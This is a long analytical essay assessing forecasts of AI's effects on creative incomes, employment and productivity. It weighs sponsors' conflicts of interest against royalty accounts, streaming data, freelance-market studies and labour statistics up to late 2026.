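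An earlier departure also has more than one explanation. Miles Brundage, who led policy research at OpenAI until October 2024, wrote that he wanted "more freedom to publish". But in *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he also called the company an exciting place for many kinds of work. Gizmodo quotes him as saying that people reviewed OpenAI's publications "from so many different angles" that publishing had become difficult. Such reviews could delay many kinds of paper, including ones favorable to the company.

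The problem may not be limited to OpenAI. Brad Carson, who chairs a political fundraising group backed by Anthropic, says that former academics have sent him policy papers that their new employers in the technology industry would not let them publish. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that Carson declined to name the companies, so nobody can check his claim.

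In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) invited outside economists to apply for $25,000 grants and access to data on how people use its products. Its suggested questions include which occupations are losing jobs to AI. It promised researchers independence in designing and analysing their studies, but they must sign a confidentiality agreement and publish through an "agreed OpenAI review path". The review's purposes include protecting users' privacy, which is reasonable, and ensuring "appropriate context", which is vague. OpenAI doesn't say whether it can block a paper, but these terms resemble the arrangement that reduced readers' trust the most in Barrios and colleagues' survey.

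### Whether warnings of job losses help to sell AI

Anthropic sells AI, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned of 10–20% unemployment. OpenAI's critics, however, assume that a company selling AI would want to play down job losses. Amodei's warning has two plausible interpretations.

Amodei may be speaking against his company's interest. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) reports that he acknowledged the contradiction in building a technology while warning about it, but thought the warning would leave workers better off. His warnings have drawn political attacks. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win favourable regulation. In October 2026, shortly before the company's stock market listing, Senator Bernie Moreno attacked Amodei's "alarmist approach" and called his comments "panic-inducing", according to Stan (2026), in *‘Panic-inducing’: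 Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario Amodei*.

The warning may also be an advertisement. An employer told that AI could do the work of half its junior office staff can work out how much it could save on wages, and an investor can work out how large the market could be. Olson (2026), in *AI’s White Collar Wipeout Is All Part of the Hype*, calls fear "the ultimate sales pitch". Moreno's attack evidently didn't frighten investors, who valued Anthropic at $1.27 trillion a few weeks later, but the valuation doesn't show that the warnings helped.

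Other AI sellers with similar interests reject warnings of mass job losses. Jensen Huang, who runs the AI chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea of AI wiping out half of all jobs "ridiculous", according to The News International's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei fires back at AI ‘doom marketing’ critics* (2026). OpenAI economist Chatterji told a European Central Bank forum that AI would not make workers redundant, as Yang reports in the Wallstreetcn article *AI会带来失业？OpenAI经济学家：不会！*. If warnings were clearly good for sales, OpenAI would have little reason to hold back research on job losses.

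The message varies even within Anthropic. In July 2026 its head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment, according to Fortune (2026). This doesn't contradict Amodei, whose forecast runs to 2030, but it suggests that Anthropic's economists can publish findings that make their chief executive's warning look less urgent. A cynic could answer that Anthropic benefits from both messages, since it can use Amodei's forecast to tell investors how powerful AI will become and McCrory's finding to reassure politicians that it has done little harm so far.

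The two readings can both be true, since someone can sincerely believe a warning that also helps the business. It would be more informative to know whether Amodei gives customers and investors the same forecast in private, and whether he revises it as employment data arrive. Even a sincere forecast can be wrong, and his is well above what most economists expect.

### The defence of interested forecasters

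Interested parties often pay for work that nobody else is doing. The British government's copyright assessment gave no estimate of creators' losses, so legislators would have had almost no figures on them without the collecting societies' studies. Companies also sometimes share data that outsiders lack. Molly Kinder, a former Brookings researcher who now runs an organisation studying AI's effects on workers, told Tiku that Anthropic has openly shared data on how people use Claude. Barrios and colleagues say they aren't recommending a ban on ties between researchers and industry, because they didn't measure the benefits of those ties.

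A disclosed sponsor doesn't make a calculation wrong either. Anyone who multiplies PMP Strategy's baseline for digital royalties by its 30% rate will get the same loss, whoever paid for the study. But readers have to trust the people who chose the 30%, so the sponsor's interest matters there. That interest should therefore count most against forecasts that depend on judgement or private data, and least against those that readers can recalculate from public sources.

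Private data may also be less useful for forecasting than companies suggest. Pamela Mishkin, who led OpenAI's economic research team for a time and left in May 2026, told Tiku that records of ChatGPT use can't show whether an AI agent is about to replace an outsourced worker. Watching the employer redesign its workflow would show this. *‘We are driving in the fog’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic also signed the economists' letter of July 2026. Korinek, who helped organise the letter, said it was "extraordinarily difficult" to anticipate what would come next. The two chief economists evidently hadn't learned enough from their companies' usage records to disagree.

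Many of the university economists whose work critics often compare with commissioned forecasts also have ties to AI companies. Between May and July 2026, Anthropic hired Korinek and Stanford's Chad Jones, and Google hired Alexander Imas of the University of Chicago. All three are on leave from their universities. Jones also joined a Federal Reserve task force on AI, as an independent expert according to Anthropic. OpenAI lists 14 projects in the first round of its grant programme, with researchers from universities including Yale, Columbia and Berkeley. Ajay Agrawal, another organiser of the letter, discloses in a statement published by NBER, an American network of economists, that he has received speaking and consulting fees and book royalties and holds shares in several technology companies.

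Even the prospect of a job could influence researchers. Stephen Casper, a Harvard professor, told Tiku that most people on his old floor at MIT had thought about a future at Anthropic. Economists may also be poor judges of conflicts in their own field. When Barrios and colleagues described a finance paper whose author had received $1 million in consulting fees from a trading company, trust fell by 36% among specialists in industrial economics but only 15% among financial economists. The financial economists were more suspicious than the industrial specialists when the paper was about a merger and its author had been an expert witness in a similar case.

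Funding can also affect which questions economists study, even if every answer is honest. Stephen Kinsella, an economist at the University of Limerick, argues that AI companies' money and prestige will draw researchers away from subjects such as inequality and health. He asks who will fund the dissenters, according to Tax Research UK's *Who will fund the economic heretics* (2026). This effect would be very hard to detect by checking published forecasts, because no one would have started the missing research.

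### What happens when others repeat the figures

When the Spanish society DAMA reported CISAC's 21% estimate for film and television to its members, it dropped the words "at risk" and called the commissioned study independent. These changes removed the two details members most needed to judge the estimate.

The AI industry's figures also change as people repeat them. News outlets can name the sponsor and still leave out the limits of the evidence. eWeek mentions an OpenAI report "claiming" that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day, but doesn't say that workers estimated the savings themselves. Gizmodo also names OpenAI but writes that AI "could save the average worker" that much time. OpenAI surveyed people who worked for its customers, and the average worker may use AI far less than they do.

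Huang's objection, at least as reported, doesn't address what Amodei said. Amodei's warning was about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs, but The News International describes Huang as rejecting the idea that AI will wipe out "half of all jobs". If entry-level white-collar jobs made up a tenth of all employment, Amodei's claim would cover 5% of jobs, while the version Huang called ridiculous would cover 50%.

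Naming the source doesn't always help readers much. According to Fabo and colleagues' reply, the Financial Times wrote in 2015 that "by most accounts" QE had worked, and cited two studies in support. It gave the authors' positions at the Bank of England and the San Francisco Federal Reserve, but readers couldn't tell from this that academics' estimates were generally lower. One of the two central bankers, Martin Weale, later challenged the evidence that central bankers' estimates are unusually high.

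## What has happened to creative incomes and jobs

The collecting societies that warned of heavy losses to AI also publish their annual collections. Their latest accounts show record royalties in 2025, two years into the five-year forecast that PMP Strategy made for CISAC. These totals don't measure AI's effect directly, but they do show whether income has started to fall below what the consultants expected.

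### Royalties in 2024 and 2025

The detailed calculation in PMP Strategy's report starts with music royalties of €11.8 billion in 2023. This agrees with CISAC's own figure of €11.75 billion, given in GEMA's *Global creators’ royalties up 7.6% to new high of EUR13.1 billion* (2024). One chart in the report has the labels 10 and 16, so the forecast could appear to start at €10 billion, but given the detailed calculation, the 10 is probably just a mark on the chart's scale. A reader who started from €10 billion would wrongly conclude that creators had since beaten the forecast by a wide margin.

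In 2024 royalties for all kinds of creative work rose by 6.6% to €13.97 billion, and music royalties by 7.2% to €12.59 billion, according to GEMA's *CISAC Global Collections Report 2025* (2025). PMP Strategy had expected music royalties to reach about €12.4 billion that year if there were no AI.

Schlinger (2026) reports in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* that total royalties rose by 11.3% in 2025, to about €15.5 billion. But about 52% of the increase came from a new member, the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), which collects royalties for songwriters and publishers when Americans stream or download music. Songwriters were already earning this money, but CISAC had not counted it before.

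The increase was about €1.57 billion, so the MLC accounts for roughly €0.82 billion of it. This is plausible, since the MLC (2026) says it has processed over $4 billion in about five years. The other members' income rose by about €0.76 billion, or 5.4%, which is slightly slower than in 2024 and less than half the headline rate.

Television and radio brought in €3.31 billion, or 23.6% of music royalties, so music royalties totalled about €14.0 billion. Without the MLC, the total was about €13.2 billion, which is what PMP Strategy expected for 2025 if there were no generative AI.

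PMP Strategy doesn't give a total for what creators would collect in 2025 with AI, but its yearly path for streaming allows a rough estimate. About 12% of the five-year streaming loss falls in 2025. If the €10 billion loss it forecasts across all music followed the same timing, creators would have lost about €1.2 billion that year and collected €12.0 billion. They actually collected about 10% more than that.

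This is evidence against the forecast but doesn't refute it. AI could still have reduced royalties by the full €1.2 billion if they would otherwise have reached €14.4 billion, but that would have required growth of more than 10% a year since 2023. More likely, the losses have been smaller or later than the consultants expected. They forecast most of the loss for 2027 and 2028, so it could still happen.

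The 2025 figures for digital and live royalties appear to include other kinds of creative work, but music makes up nearly all of both.

| Source of royalties | Yearly growth PMP Strategy expected without AI, 2024–28 | Growth in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Digital | 9% | About 12% without the MLC |
| Live and background | 7% | 7.7% |
| TV and radio | 1% | About −3% |

Digital royalties, where PMP Strategy expects the heaviest losses, grew faster than the firm's no-AI baseline. One reason may be that collecting societies have been negotiating better terms. CISAC's *Global Collections Report* (2025) attributes the 2024 growth in digital royalties to more subscribers and new contracts. Better contracts can hide a loss to AI, because a society with a higher rate may collect more even while its members' share of listening falls.

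Only income from television and radio fell short. PMP Strategy expects AI to take 22% of this income by 2028, mainly by supplying background music for cheaper programmes, so the fall could be an early sign of that loss. But broadcasting royalties also fell in 2023, before AI music was widely used, and CISAC blamed shrinking audiences and weak television advertising.

The societies that paid for Goldmedia's studies have also done well. Sacem distributed €1.502 billion in 2025, 9% more than in 2024, according to CISAC's *2025 Results* (2026). Its collections from abroad rose by 13%, while those in France were roughly stable. GEMA (2026) reports that growth in live and online music more than offset declines in advertising and physical recordings. APRA AMCOS (2026) calls its 2025–26 results record-breaking.

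An outside estimate from Midia Research, a British media analysis firm, is similar. The firm puts the latest growth in music publishers' revenue at almost 10%, to $12.2 billion (Schlinger, 2026, *Midia sieht starkes Wachstum im Music Publishing*). Exchange rates may explain some of the difference from CISAC's underlying 5.4%, because the dollar weakened against the euro in 2025.

CISAC hasn't softened its warnings despite these results. When it announced the 2024 figures, it said that unlicensed generative AI could divert "up to 25% of creators’ royalties, equivalent to €8.5 billion annually". A quarter of that year's royalties would be €3.5 billion. The €8.5 billion appears to be the sum of two losses that PMP Strategy forecast for 2028: €4 billion in music and €4.5 billion in film and television. Most of the film and television losses aren't royalties.

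### AI music on streaming services

PMP Strategy forecast that AI tracks replacing human music would take 5% of streaming revenue in 2025. No streaming service publishes how much it pays for AI music, but the French service Deezer, which built a tool to detect AI tracks, publishes their share of uploads and plays.

In 2026 Deezer reported that AI tracks made up more than half of daily uploads on peak days but only 1–3% of streams. It also found that up to 85% of streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent, meaning that someone used bots to play the tracks and collect royalties. At that rate, real listening to AI music would be 0.15–0.45% of all streams. Late in 2025, the year the forecast refers to, Deezer had put AI tracks' share of all streams, including fraudulent ones, at about 0.5%.

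So the forecast was far too high for Deezer. Even the top figure of 3%, which includes every fraudulent play, is below 5%, and Deezer tries to withhold royalties from those plays.

Deezer is an imperfect test, however, because it labels AI tracks and keeps them out of its automatic recommendations and its editors' playlists. PMP Strategy's forecast depends largely on streaming services promoting cheap AI tracks. A low share on Deezer may mean that listeners don't want AI music, or only that Deezer doesn't promote it. Deezer's detection tool may also miss tracks from unfamiliar generators and songs made partly with AI.

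Deezer is also much smaller than Spotify, Apple Music or YouTube. If AI tracks earned 0.5% of revenue on services covering half of the market, they would need to earn 9.5% on the others for the forecast to be right. A share that large would be easy to see in the accounts of record companies and publishers, unless they owned many of the AI tracks themselves.

Record companies' revenue shows no sign of such a loss. IFPI's *Global Music Report 2026* reports that their streaming revenue rose by 7.7% in 2025 to over $22 billion, and revenue from paid subscriptions by 8.8%. IFPI represents the record companies and, like CISAC, wants AI developers to pay for music, so it has little reason to hide evidence of losses. The 5% forecast for 2025 was therefore probably too high for the whole market, although only comparable data from the largest services could settle the question.

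Fraud harms human musicians when services fail to catch it, because a composer loses as much when a bot plays an AI track as when a person does. Better fraud detection could prevent that loss, but not losses from listeners preferring AI music.

### Losses that the totals conceal

Total income can rise while some of the people who earn it lose their livelihoods. For example, CISAC's "live and background" category combines concerts with music in shops and cafés, which AI can replace more easily. From 2019 to 2023, royalties from live music rose by 24%, but those from background music rose by only 6.1%. If live royalties kept growing at that pace, the category's total could rise despite a substantial fall in background royalties.

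Other losses would not appear in the societies' accounts. PMP Strategy expects AI to do best in music for videos, shops and advertisements. It forecasts that businesses will spend €7.8 billion on this music in 2028 and that AI will supply 57% of it. Composers often sell such production music for a single fee, with no later royalties, so losses in this segment are among the hardest to observe. If an advertising agency generates its own tracks instead of buying them, the composers lose the fee but CISAC's total stays the same.

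Royalties are an even poorer guide to incomes in film and television. CISAC's members collected only €0.73 billion for audiovisual creators in 2024, 1.1% more than the year before. Most of the forecast loss is in fees paid under thousands of private contracts, which royalty data don't cover.

SACD, a French society for playwrights, screenwriters and directors, collected less in 2025. Satellifacts' *SACD : niveau record des répartitions et baisse des perceptions en 2025* (2026) attributes this to a decline in audiovisual income. SACD's payments to authors still reached a record, which is possible because societies often pay out money they collected earlier. The fall in collections would be expected if broadcasters were earning less, so it isn't good evidence of harm from AI. If a producer used AI to shorten a writer's contract, the writer's fee would fall first, and SACD's collections might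 change little for years.

Freelance websites provide better evidence because they record each commission, and because researchers can compare work that AI does well with work that it doesn't. This comparison removes the effects of whatever affected all freelancers, such as the end of the pandemic boom in online work.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied the freelance website Upwork in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (2024). After ChatGPT appeared, freelancers in writing-related work won about 2% fewer jobs a month than other freelancers and earned about 5% less. After the release of the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney, designers and illustrators won about 4% fewer jobs and earned about 9% less by the same comparison. Freelancers with strong records weren't protected.

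Ozge Demirci, Jonas Hannane and Xinrong Zhu found larger effects in *Who Is AI Replacing?* (2025). Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, advertised jobs in fields such as writing and programming fell by 21% compared with jobs that need more manual work. Advertisements for image creation fell by 17% after image generators appeared. The two results don't conflict, because this study counted the jobs clients offered, while Hui and colleagues followed individual freelancers.

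Both studies provide stronger evidence of displacement than any royalty account, but their estimates may be too high. A client who saves money on writing may spend it on video editing, and the extra video jobs would make the fall in writing jobs look larger than it was. Clients may also have moved work to another website or to their own staff. But both studies cover the first years of tools that have since improved a lot, so the losses could now be greater.

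Some of the losses among translators began well before ChatGPT. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets with heavier and lighter use of Google Translate. They estimated that the United States would have had about 28,000 more translation jobs between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. Most of the difference came from jobs that employers never created rather than from dismissals, so someone who looked only at total employment could have missed the effect.

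Samuel Goldberg and Tai Lam studied a large marketplace for stock images in *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (2025). After it began to accept AI images, the total number on sale rose sharply, and buyers gained from the wider choice, but the number made without AI fell. That decline is close to what composers fear on streaming services. Unlike Deezer, the image marketplace let AI work compete on similar terms.

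In January 2024, the Society of Authors, a British trade union, surveyed its members, and 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI. These figures have no comparison group, and members with a grievance may have been more likely to reply. The figures also don't show how much work each person lost.

Evidence on dubbing is weaker still. Amazon started testing AI-assisted dubbing on its streaming service in 2025, then withdrew AI-generated English dubs of several anime series that December after viewers complained. This shows that poor quality can slow adoption, but it doesn't show how the pay of voice actors or the translators who adapt scripts has changed. PMP Strategy's forecast that translators in film and television will lose 56% of their direct payments remains untested.

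The best evidence of harm comes from illustrators, writers and translators who sell individual pieces of work, while composers' royalties have so far held up. This fits how they earn money, since a client can replace an illustrator on the next commission, but a composer whose songs are already popular keeps earning from them for years.

### Jobs in American entertainment

CVL Economics forecast that AI would disrupt about 203,800 entertainment jobs by the end of 2026. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics won't publish employment figures for December 2026 until January 2027, and they will be difficult to interpret.

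Strikes badly distorted the starting point for comparison. Hollywood's writers stopped work from May to September 2023 and its actors from July to November. Employment in the American film and sound recording industries fell by about 45,000 between May and September, which the Bureau attributed to the labour disputes. That fall is equal to more than a third of the 118,500 film, television and animation jobs that CVL Economics expected AI to disrupt. A comparison that starts from the autumn of 2023 could make later years look like a recovery, while one that starts from 2022 would wrongly count the strikes' effects as effects of AI.

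Studios were also making fewer programmes after streaming companies cut their spending. The television network FX counted about 600 scripted series in the United States in 2022 and 516 in 2023. Producers moved some of the remaining work to countries with generous tax credits. In Los Angeles County, employment in the film industry fell from about 142,000 in 2022 to about 100,000 at the end of 2024, according to official figures reported by the Wall Street Journal. Most of that fall came before AI could produce video good enough for ordinary television.

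The official category also differs from the workforce CVL Economics studied. It includes cinema ticket sellers but leaves out self-employed artists, whom studios can stop hiring without dismissing anyone.

A fairer test would compare occupations within the industry. About a third of the managers in CVL Economics' survey expected AI to displace sound editors and 3D modellers, among others. If studios are making fewer films, they should need fewer sound editors, carpenters and drivers, whereas if AI is responsible, employment of sound editors and modellers should fall much further than that of carpenters. The test would also have to account for the kind of films being made, because an animated film needs many modellers and hardly any carpenters.

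So the fall in Hollywood employment neither confirms CVL Economics' forecast of disruption nor counts against it.

### A forecast that has expired

The period covered by an older forecast for the creative industries has already ended. In 2010 the French consultancy TERA published *Building a Digital Economy*, a study of online piracy, for an anti-piracy campaign run by the International Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. TERA forecast that the European Union's creative industries could lose up to 1.2 million jobs to piracy by 2015, and €240 billion in revenue from 2008 to 2015.

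TERA estimated that piracy had eliminated about 185,000 jobs in 2008. Its forecast of 1.2 million lost jobs by 2015 required the loss to grow by about 31% a year. TERA based this growth on internet traffic forecasts by Cisco, a network equipment maker, assuming that piracy would rise in line with all consumer traffic. In a second scenario, piracy rose only in line with file-sharing traffic, and the loss was about 610,000 jobs. The sponsor's publicity featured the higher figure.

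The assumption about traffic was the weakest part of the study. Legal film streaming creates a lot of traffic, so TERA's method counted growth in legal services as growth in piracy. Judging the success of AI music by upload counts would be a similar mistake.

Joe Karaganis of the Social Science Research Council, an American research organisation, criticised the study soon after it appeared. He argued that people who don't pay for a film spend the money on something else, so piracy moves jobs between industries more than it destroys them. Economists find the same substitution in studies of stadiums. He also pointed out that Europe imports many of its films and much of its software from the United States, so part of the lost revenue would not have paid for European jobs.

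Nobody can observe how many people would have worked in Europe's creative industries in 2015 without piracy, but what happened doesn't fit a rapidly worsening crisis. A 2014 study by the consultancy EY, supported by Europe's collecting societies, found that employment in the cultural and creative industries grew by about 0.7% a year from 2008 to 2012, while total EU employment fell. Worldwide, recorded music revenue started growing again in 2015, the last year of the forecast. It rose by 6.4% in 2025, the eleventh increase in a row, according to AFP's *Key highlights from IFPI Global Music Report 2026* (2026).

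The European Commission also paid for a direct test of whether piracy replaces sales. In 2014 the consultancy Ecorys surveyed nearly 30,000 people in six EU countries about what they bought and what they pirated. Overall, the study found no robust evidence that piracy reduced sales, although the margin of error was too wide to rule out a real effect. Recent hit films were the exception, with every ten illegal viewings replacing about four legal ones. The Commission didn't publish the results until 2017, after a member of the European Parliament obtained them through a document request.

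TERA's figure of 1.2 million jobs was therefore almost certainly far too high, even though film companies did lose sales to piracy.

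## What has happened to employment and productivity

Economists could compare TERA's piracy forecast with employment in Europe's creative industries. Forecasts about AI and jobs are often harder to check, even after their target dates have passed, because nobody counts the jobs that AI creates or destroys.

### Job forecasts whose dates have passed

The research firm Gartner, which advises companies on buying technology, predicted in *By 2020, Artificial Intelligence Will Create More Jobs Than It Eliminates* (2017) that AI would create 2.3 million jobs in 2020 and eliminate 1.8 million. For 2018, it predicted that AI would create 768,000 jobs and eliminate 943,000.

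Neither prediction has a measured outcome, because statistical agencies classify jobs by occupation and industry, not by whether AI created them. Total employment can't be used instead, because it also reflects events unrelated to AI. American employers alone cut more than 20 million jobs in April 2020 because of the pandemic, about 40 times the net gain Gartner expected for the whole year.

Gartner's prediction that one in five workers with mostly non-routine tasks would rely on AI by 2022 is easier to check. The closest figures come from a European Central Bank survey of 11 euro-area countries, in which 26% of workers used AI at work in 2024, 41% in 2025 and 52% in 2026, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026). If only a quarter of workers used AI at all more than a year after ChatGPT's release, Gartner was probably right that use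 would grow but a year or two early.

The World Economic Forum's *The Future of Jobs Report 2020* forecast that a new division of labour between people and machines could displace 85 million jobs and create 97 million by 2025. The Forum, which runs the Davos meetings and gets much of its income from large companies, based this forecast on a survey of employers in 26 economies. These employers expected declining occupations to shrink from 15.4% of their workforces to 9%, and emerging ones to grow from 7.8% to 13.5%.

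Those answers seem to imply a net loss. If the fall of 6.4 percentage points represents 85 million jobs, the rise of 5.7 points represents about 76 million, not the 97 million the forum forecast. The forum may have weighted countries and industries differently, but the chapter doesn't show the calculation. More employers expected to reduce their workforce (43%) than to expand it (34%). Two years earlier, NZ Herald reports, the forum had forecast 75 million jobs lost and 133 million created, so its expected net gain had fallen from 58 million to 12 million.

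Nobody has counted the jobs displaced and created, but the forum also forecast that people and machines would split working time equally by 2025. In its 2025 report, employers said that people did 47% of tasks mostly alone, machines did 22%, and the two did the rest together. If the shared tasks are divided evenly, machines did about 37%, well short of half.

Some older predictions failed more clearly because they included a specific outcome and a deadline. According to Chicago Booth Review, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, but in 1985 they still could not.

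### The occupations that Frey and Osborne ranked as most at risk

Frey and Osborne say that their 47% figure measured exposure, but many people read it as a forecast. American employers have added more than 20 million jobs since 2013, so nothing close to half of all jobs has disappeared.

The ratings of individual occupations had mixed success. Frey and Osborne gave telemarketers a 99% probability of being automatable, and the number of American telemarketers fell by more than half over the next decade. They gave accountants and auditors 94%, and in 2020 the World Economic Forum also listed these jobs as increasingly redundant. Yet their number in the United States rose from about 1.1 million in 2013 to more than 1.4 million in 2023.

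Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez of the OECD made a broader check in *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), using later automation-risk ratings that build on Frey and Osborne's. Across 21 countries, employment grew by 6% in the occupations most at risk and by 18% in the others between 2012 and 2019. Automation may not explain the whole difference, since factory jobs also moved abroad in those years. The ratings gave some idea of which occupations would grow slowly, but no useful estimate of how many jobs would disappear.

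### Jobs since the release of ChatGPT

Economists at the Budget Lab at Yale, a non-partisan policy research centre, track the occupational mix, which is the share of workers in each occupation. If clerks fell from 10% to 7% of the workforce and nurses rose from 5% to 8%, the mix would shift by three percentage points. In the 33 months after ChatGPT's release, the mix followed a pattern similar to the one when personal computers and the internet arrived, according to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025).

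The lab's analysis of 14 October 2026 similarly found no connection between its measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, and still no clear link between AI's arrival and changes in the occupational mix, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). This is good evidence against a general upheaval, but the occupational mix would hardly change if employers in every occupation hired fewer beginners.

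Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, linked surveys about chatbot use to official Danish data on individual workers' earnings and hours. The first version of the paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, covered 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations at 7,000 workplaces. They compared changes in chatbot users' pay and hours with changes for similar non-users.

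Most employers in these occupations had introduced chatbots, and workers reported that they were more productive, but Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or hours. A later summary of *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* rules out effects larger than 2% after two years, even among heavy users and in early-career jobs. An important weakness is that comparing users with non-users would not detect a case where AI reduced demand for everyone in an occupation, because both groups would lose equally.

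Economists at the European Central Bank used a 2025 survey of around 5,000 companies to study whether companies that use AI are cutting staff, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI not yet replacing jobs in Europe, ECB study finds* (2026). They found no overall difference in job creation or job cuts between companies that used AI and those that didn't, though frequent users were 4% more likely to hire, according to Free Malaysia Today's *AI not hitting European jobs for now, says ECB* (2026). The economists concluded that intensive AI use and investment "are not yet replacing jobs". However, this conclusion rests on companies' hiring plans for the next year rather than what they later did. Thriving companies may also be more likely both to buy AI and to recruit.

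### The dispute over young workers

The strongest evidence of harm concerns people at the start of their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, a large American payroll company, covering 3.5 to 5 million employees each month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure to AI. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three.

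If each set of occupations had started with 100 young workers, the exposed set would now have 89 and the other 110. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a gap of 19% because 89 is 19% below 110. Some readers mistake such figures for an actual fall in employment. Hamel and Zanini (2026), in *Closing the AI Hype Gap*, write that the number of young workers in exposed jobs "declined 16 percent", but the 16% in an earlier version of Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper was also a relative decline.

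Older workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the ADP sample grew by about 6%. Employers seem to have hired fewer young people for exposed jobs rather than dismissed more of them. The declines are concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help them do the tasks.

The affected group is fairly small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of the sample in November 2022, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June 2026 Update* (2026), and about 57% of them worked in the more exposed occupations. The 21 jobs missing from every 100 in this group therefore equal about 0.9% of all employment in the sample.

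By the same measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025. If it kept widening at that pace, it would reach about 36% in May 2030, at the end of the five years in Dario Amodei's warning. That would be a serious loss for young people but less than half of entry-level white-collar jobs, even if AI caused all of it.

Researchers mainly disagree about how much of the gap AI caused. Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues (2026), in *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT*, used American unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025 to estimate how likely workers in each occupation were to be claiming benefits. That risk began rising in AI-exposed occupations in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, then levelled off. They also examined the LinkedIn profiles of more than 10 million people and found that graduates from 2021 onwards were less likely than earlier graduates to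 enter exposed jobs. For the classes of 2021 and 2022, the shortfall began before ChatGPT's release.

Interest rates began to rise sharply in March 2022. When Frank and colleagues allowed for the possibility that higher rates affected AI-exposed occupations more than others, the extra unemployment risk in those occupations after ChatGPT's release was no longer statistically significant. Technology companies were also reversing their pandemic hiring, and a change in tax law had made software developers more expensive to employ.

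Frank is affiliated with Microsoft's AI Economy Institute, and Microsoft benefits if people don't blame AI for job losses. But both teams include members of Stanford's Digital Economy Lab, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues report much of the evidence against their own interpretation:

| Check | Result for workers aged 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Most exposed fifth of occupations compared with the least exposed fifth, no adjustment | 18 percentage points lower employment growth |
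| After allowing for interest rates | Still 18 points |
| After allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation | 9 points |
| Payroll sample, 2022–24 | 13 points |
| National census survey, 2022–24 | 2 points, and possibly zero |

The adjustment for education is hard to interpret. If the pandemic harmed graduates' education, ignoring education would overstate AI's effect. But AI is also good at the kind of knowledge universities teach, so adjusting for education could remove part of AI's real effect.

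A correction after the pandemic can explain the early timing but not the whole decline. Employment in the most exposed occupations, relative to the least exposed, rose by about 13 points by mid-2020, returned to its earlier level by November 2022, and then fell about 17 points more. The gap kept widening after interest rates peaked. Unemployment insurance records can also miss new graduates, who often can't claim benefits because they have never had a job, so claims could level off while employers continued to hire fewer beginners. The LinkedIn data end in 2024.

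Newer studies also find that the problem is in hiring. *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI* (Kaymak, 2026) finds that unemployment has risen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, especially among the young, because people take longer to find work. An earlier analysis by the Economic Innovation Group, cited by Hamel and Zanini, found that up to early 2025 unemployment had risen less among the most exposed workers (0.3 percentage points) than among the least exposed (0.94). Either the pattern has changed since then or the result depends on the method.

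A Census Bureau working paper, *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13% for graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, partly because they took jobs in lower-paying industries. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) finds no jump in graduate unemployment in the summer of 2026. Both findings can be right, because a programming graduate who works in a café isn't unemployed, and only some graduates studied the most exposed subjects.

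AI is not the only reason that people struggle to find work. Borovičková and Macaluso (2026) calculate in *Aggregate or Structural?* that workers less exposed to AI account for about half of the fall in the American job-finding rate since mid-2023.

Studies of pay disagree even more. *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), from the asset manager Apollo, reports that real wage growth fell by 6.7% in exposed occupations, with no detectable effect on employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a large gap in young workers' employment but little difference in base pay. *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) reports that average earnings rose sharply in the more exposed occupations in 2024 and 2025. These studies use different measures of exposure and pay, so none supports a firm conclusion about wages.

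AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, but by how much is very uncertain. There is no sign yet of the mass displacement that the most alarming forecasts describe. American unemployment was 4.2% in September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Job Growth Cools as Research Flags Slower Hiring for Young Workers* (2026).

### Productivity

American output per hour grew by between 2% and 3% in 2025, compared with an average of about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019. Quarterly figures for 2026 may still be revised, and such revisions are often large enough to change the conclusions drawn from the figures.

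Some officials already attribute part of the improvement to AI. Curran's *Cook says Fed may not be able to counter AI-driven job loss* quotes Lisa Cook, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, speaking in February 2026 of a "productivity boom" and of what would happen if AI "continues to raise productivity". Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, takes the opposite view, and Hamel and Zanini quote him as writing that "you don't see AI in the employment data, productivity data, or inflation data".

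Productivity growth was already above 2% in 2024, when fewer people used AI at work, which gives some support to the sceptics. Productivity can also rise because companies become reluctant to hire. If a company's sales grow by 3% and its staff work no more hours, its output per hour rises by 3% whether the cause is AI, better machinery or people working harder.

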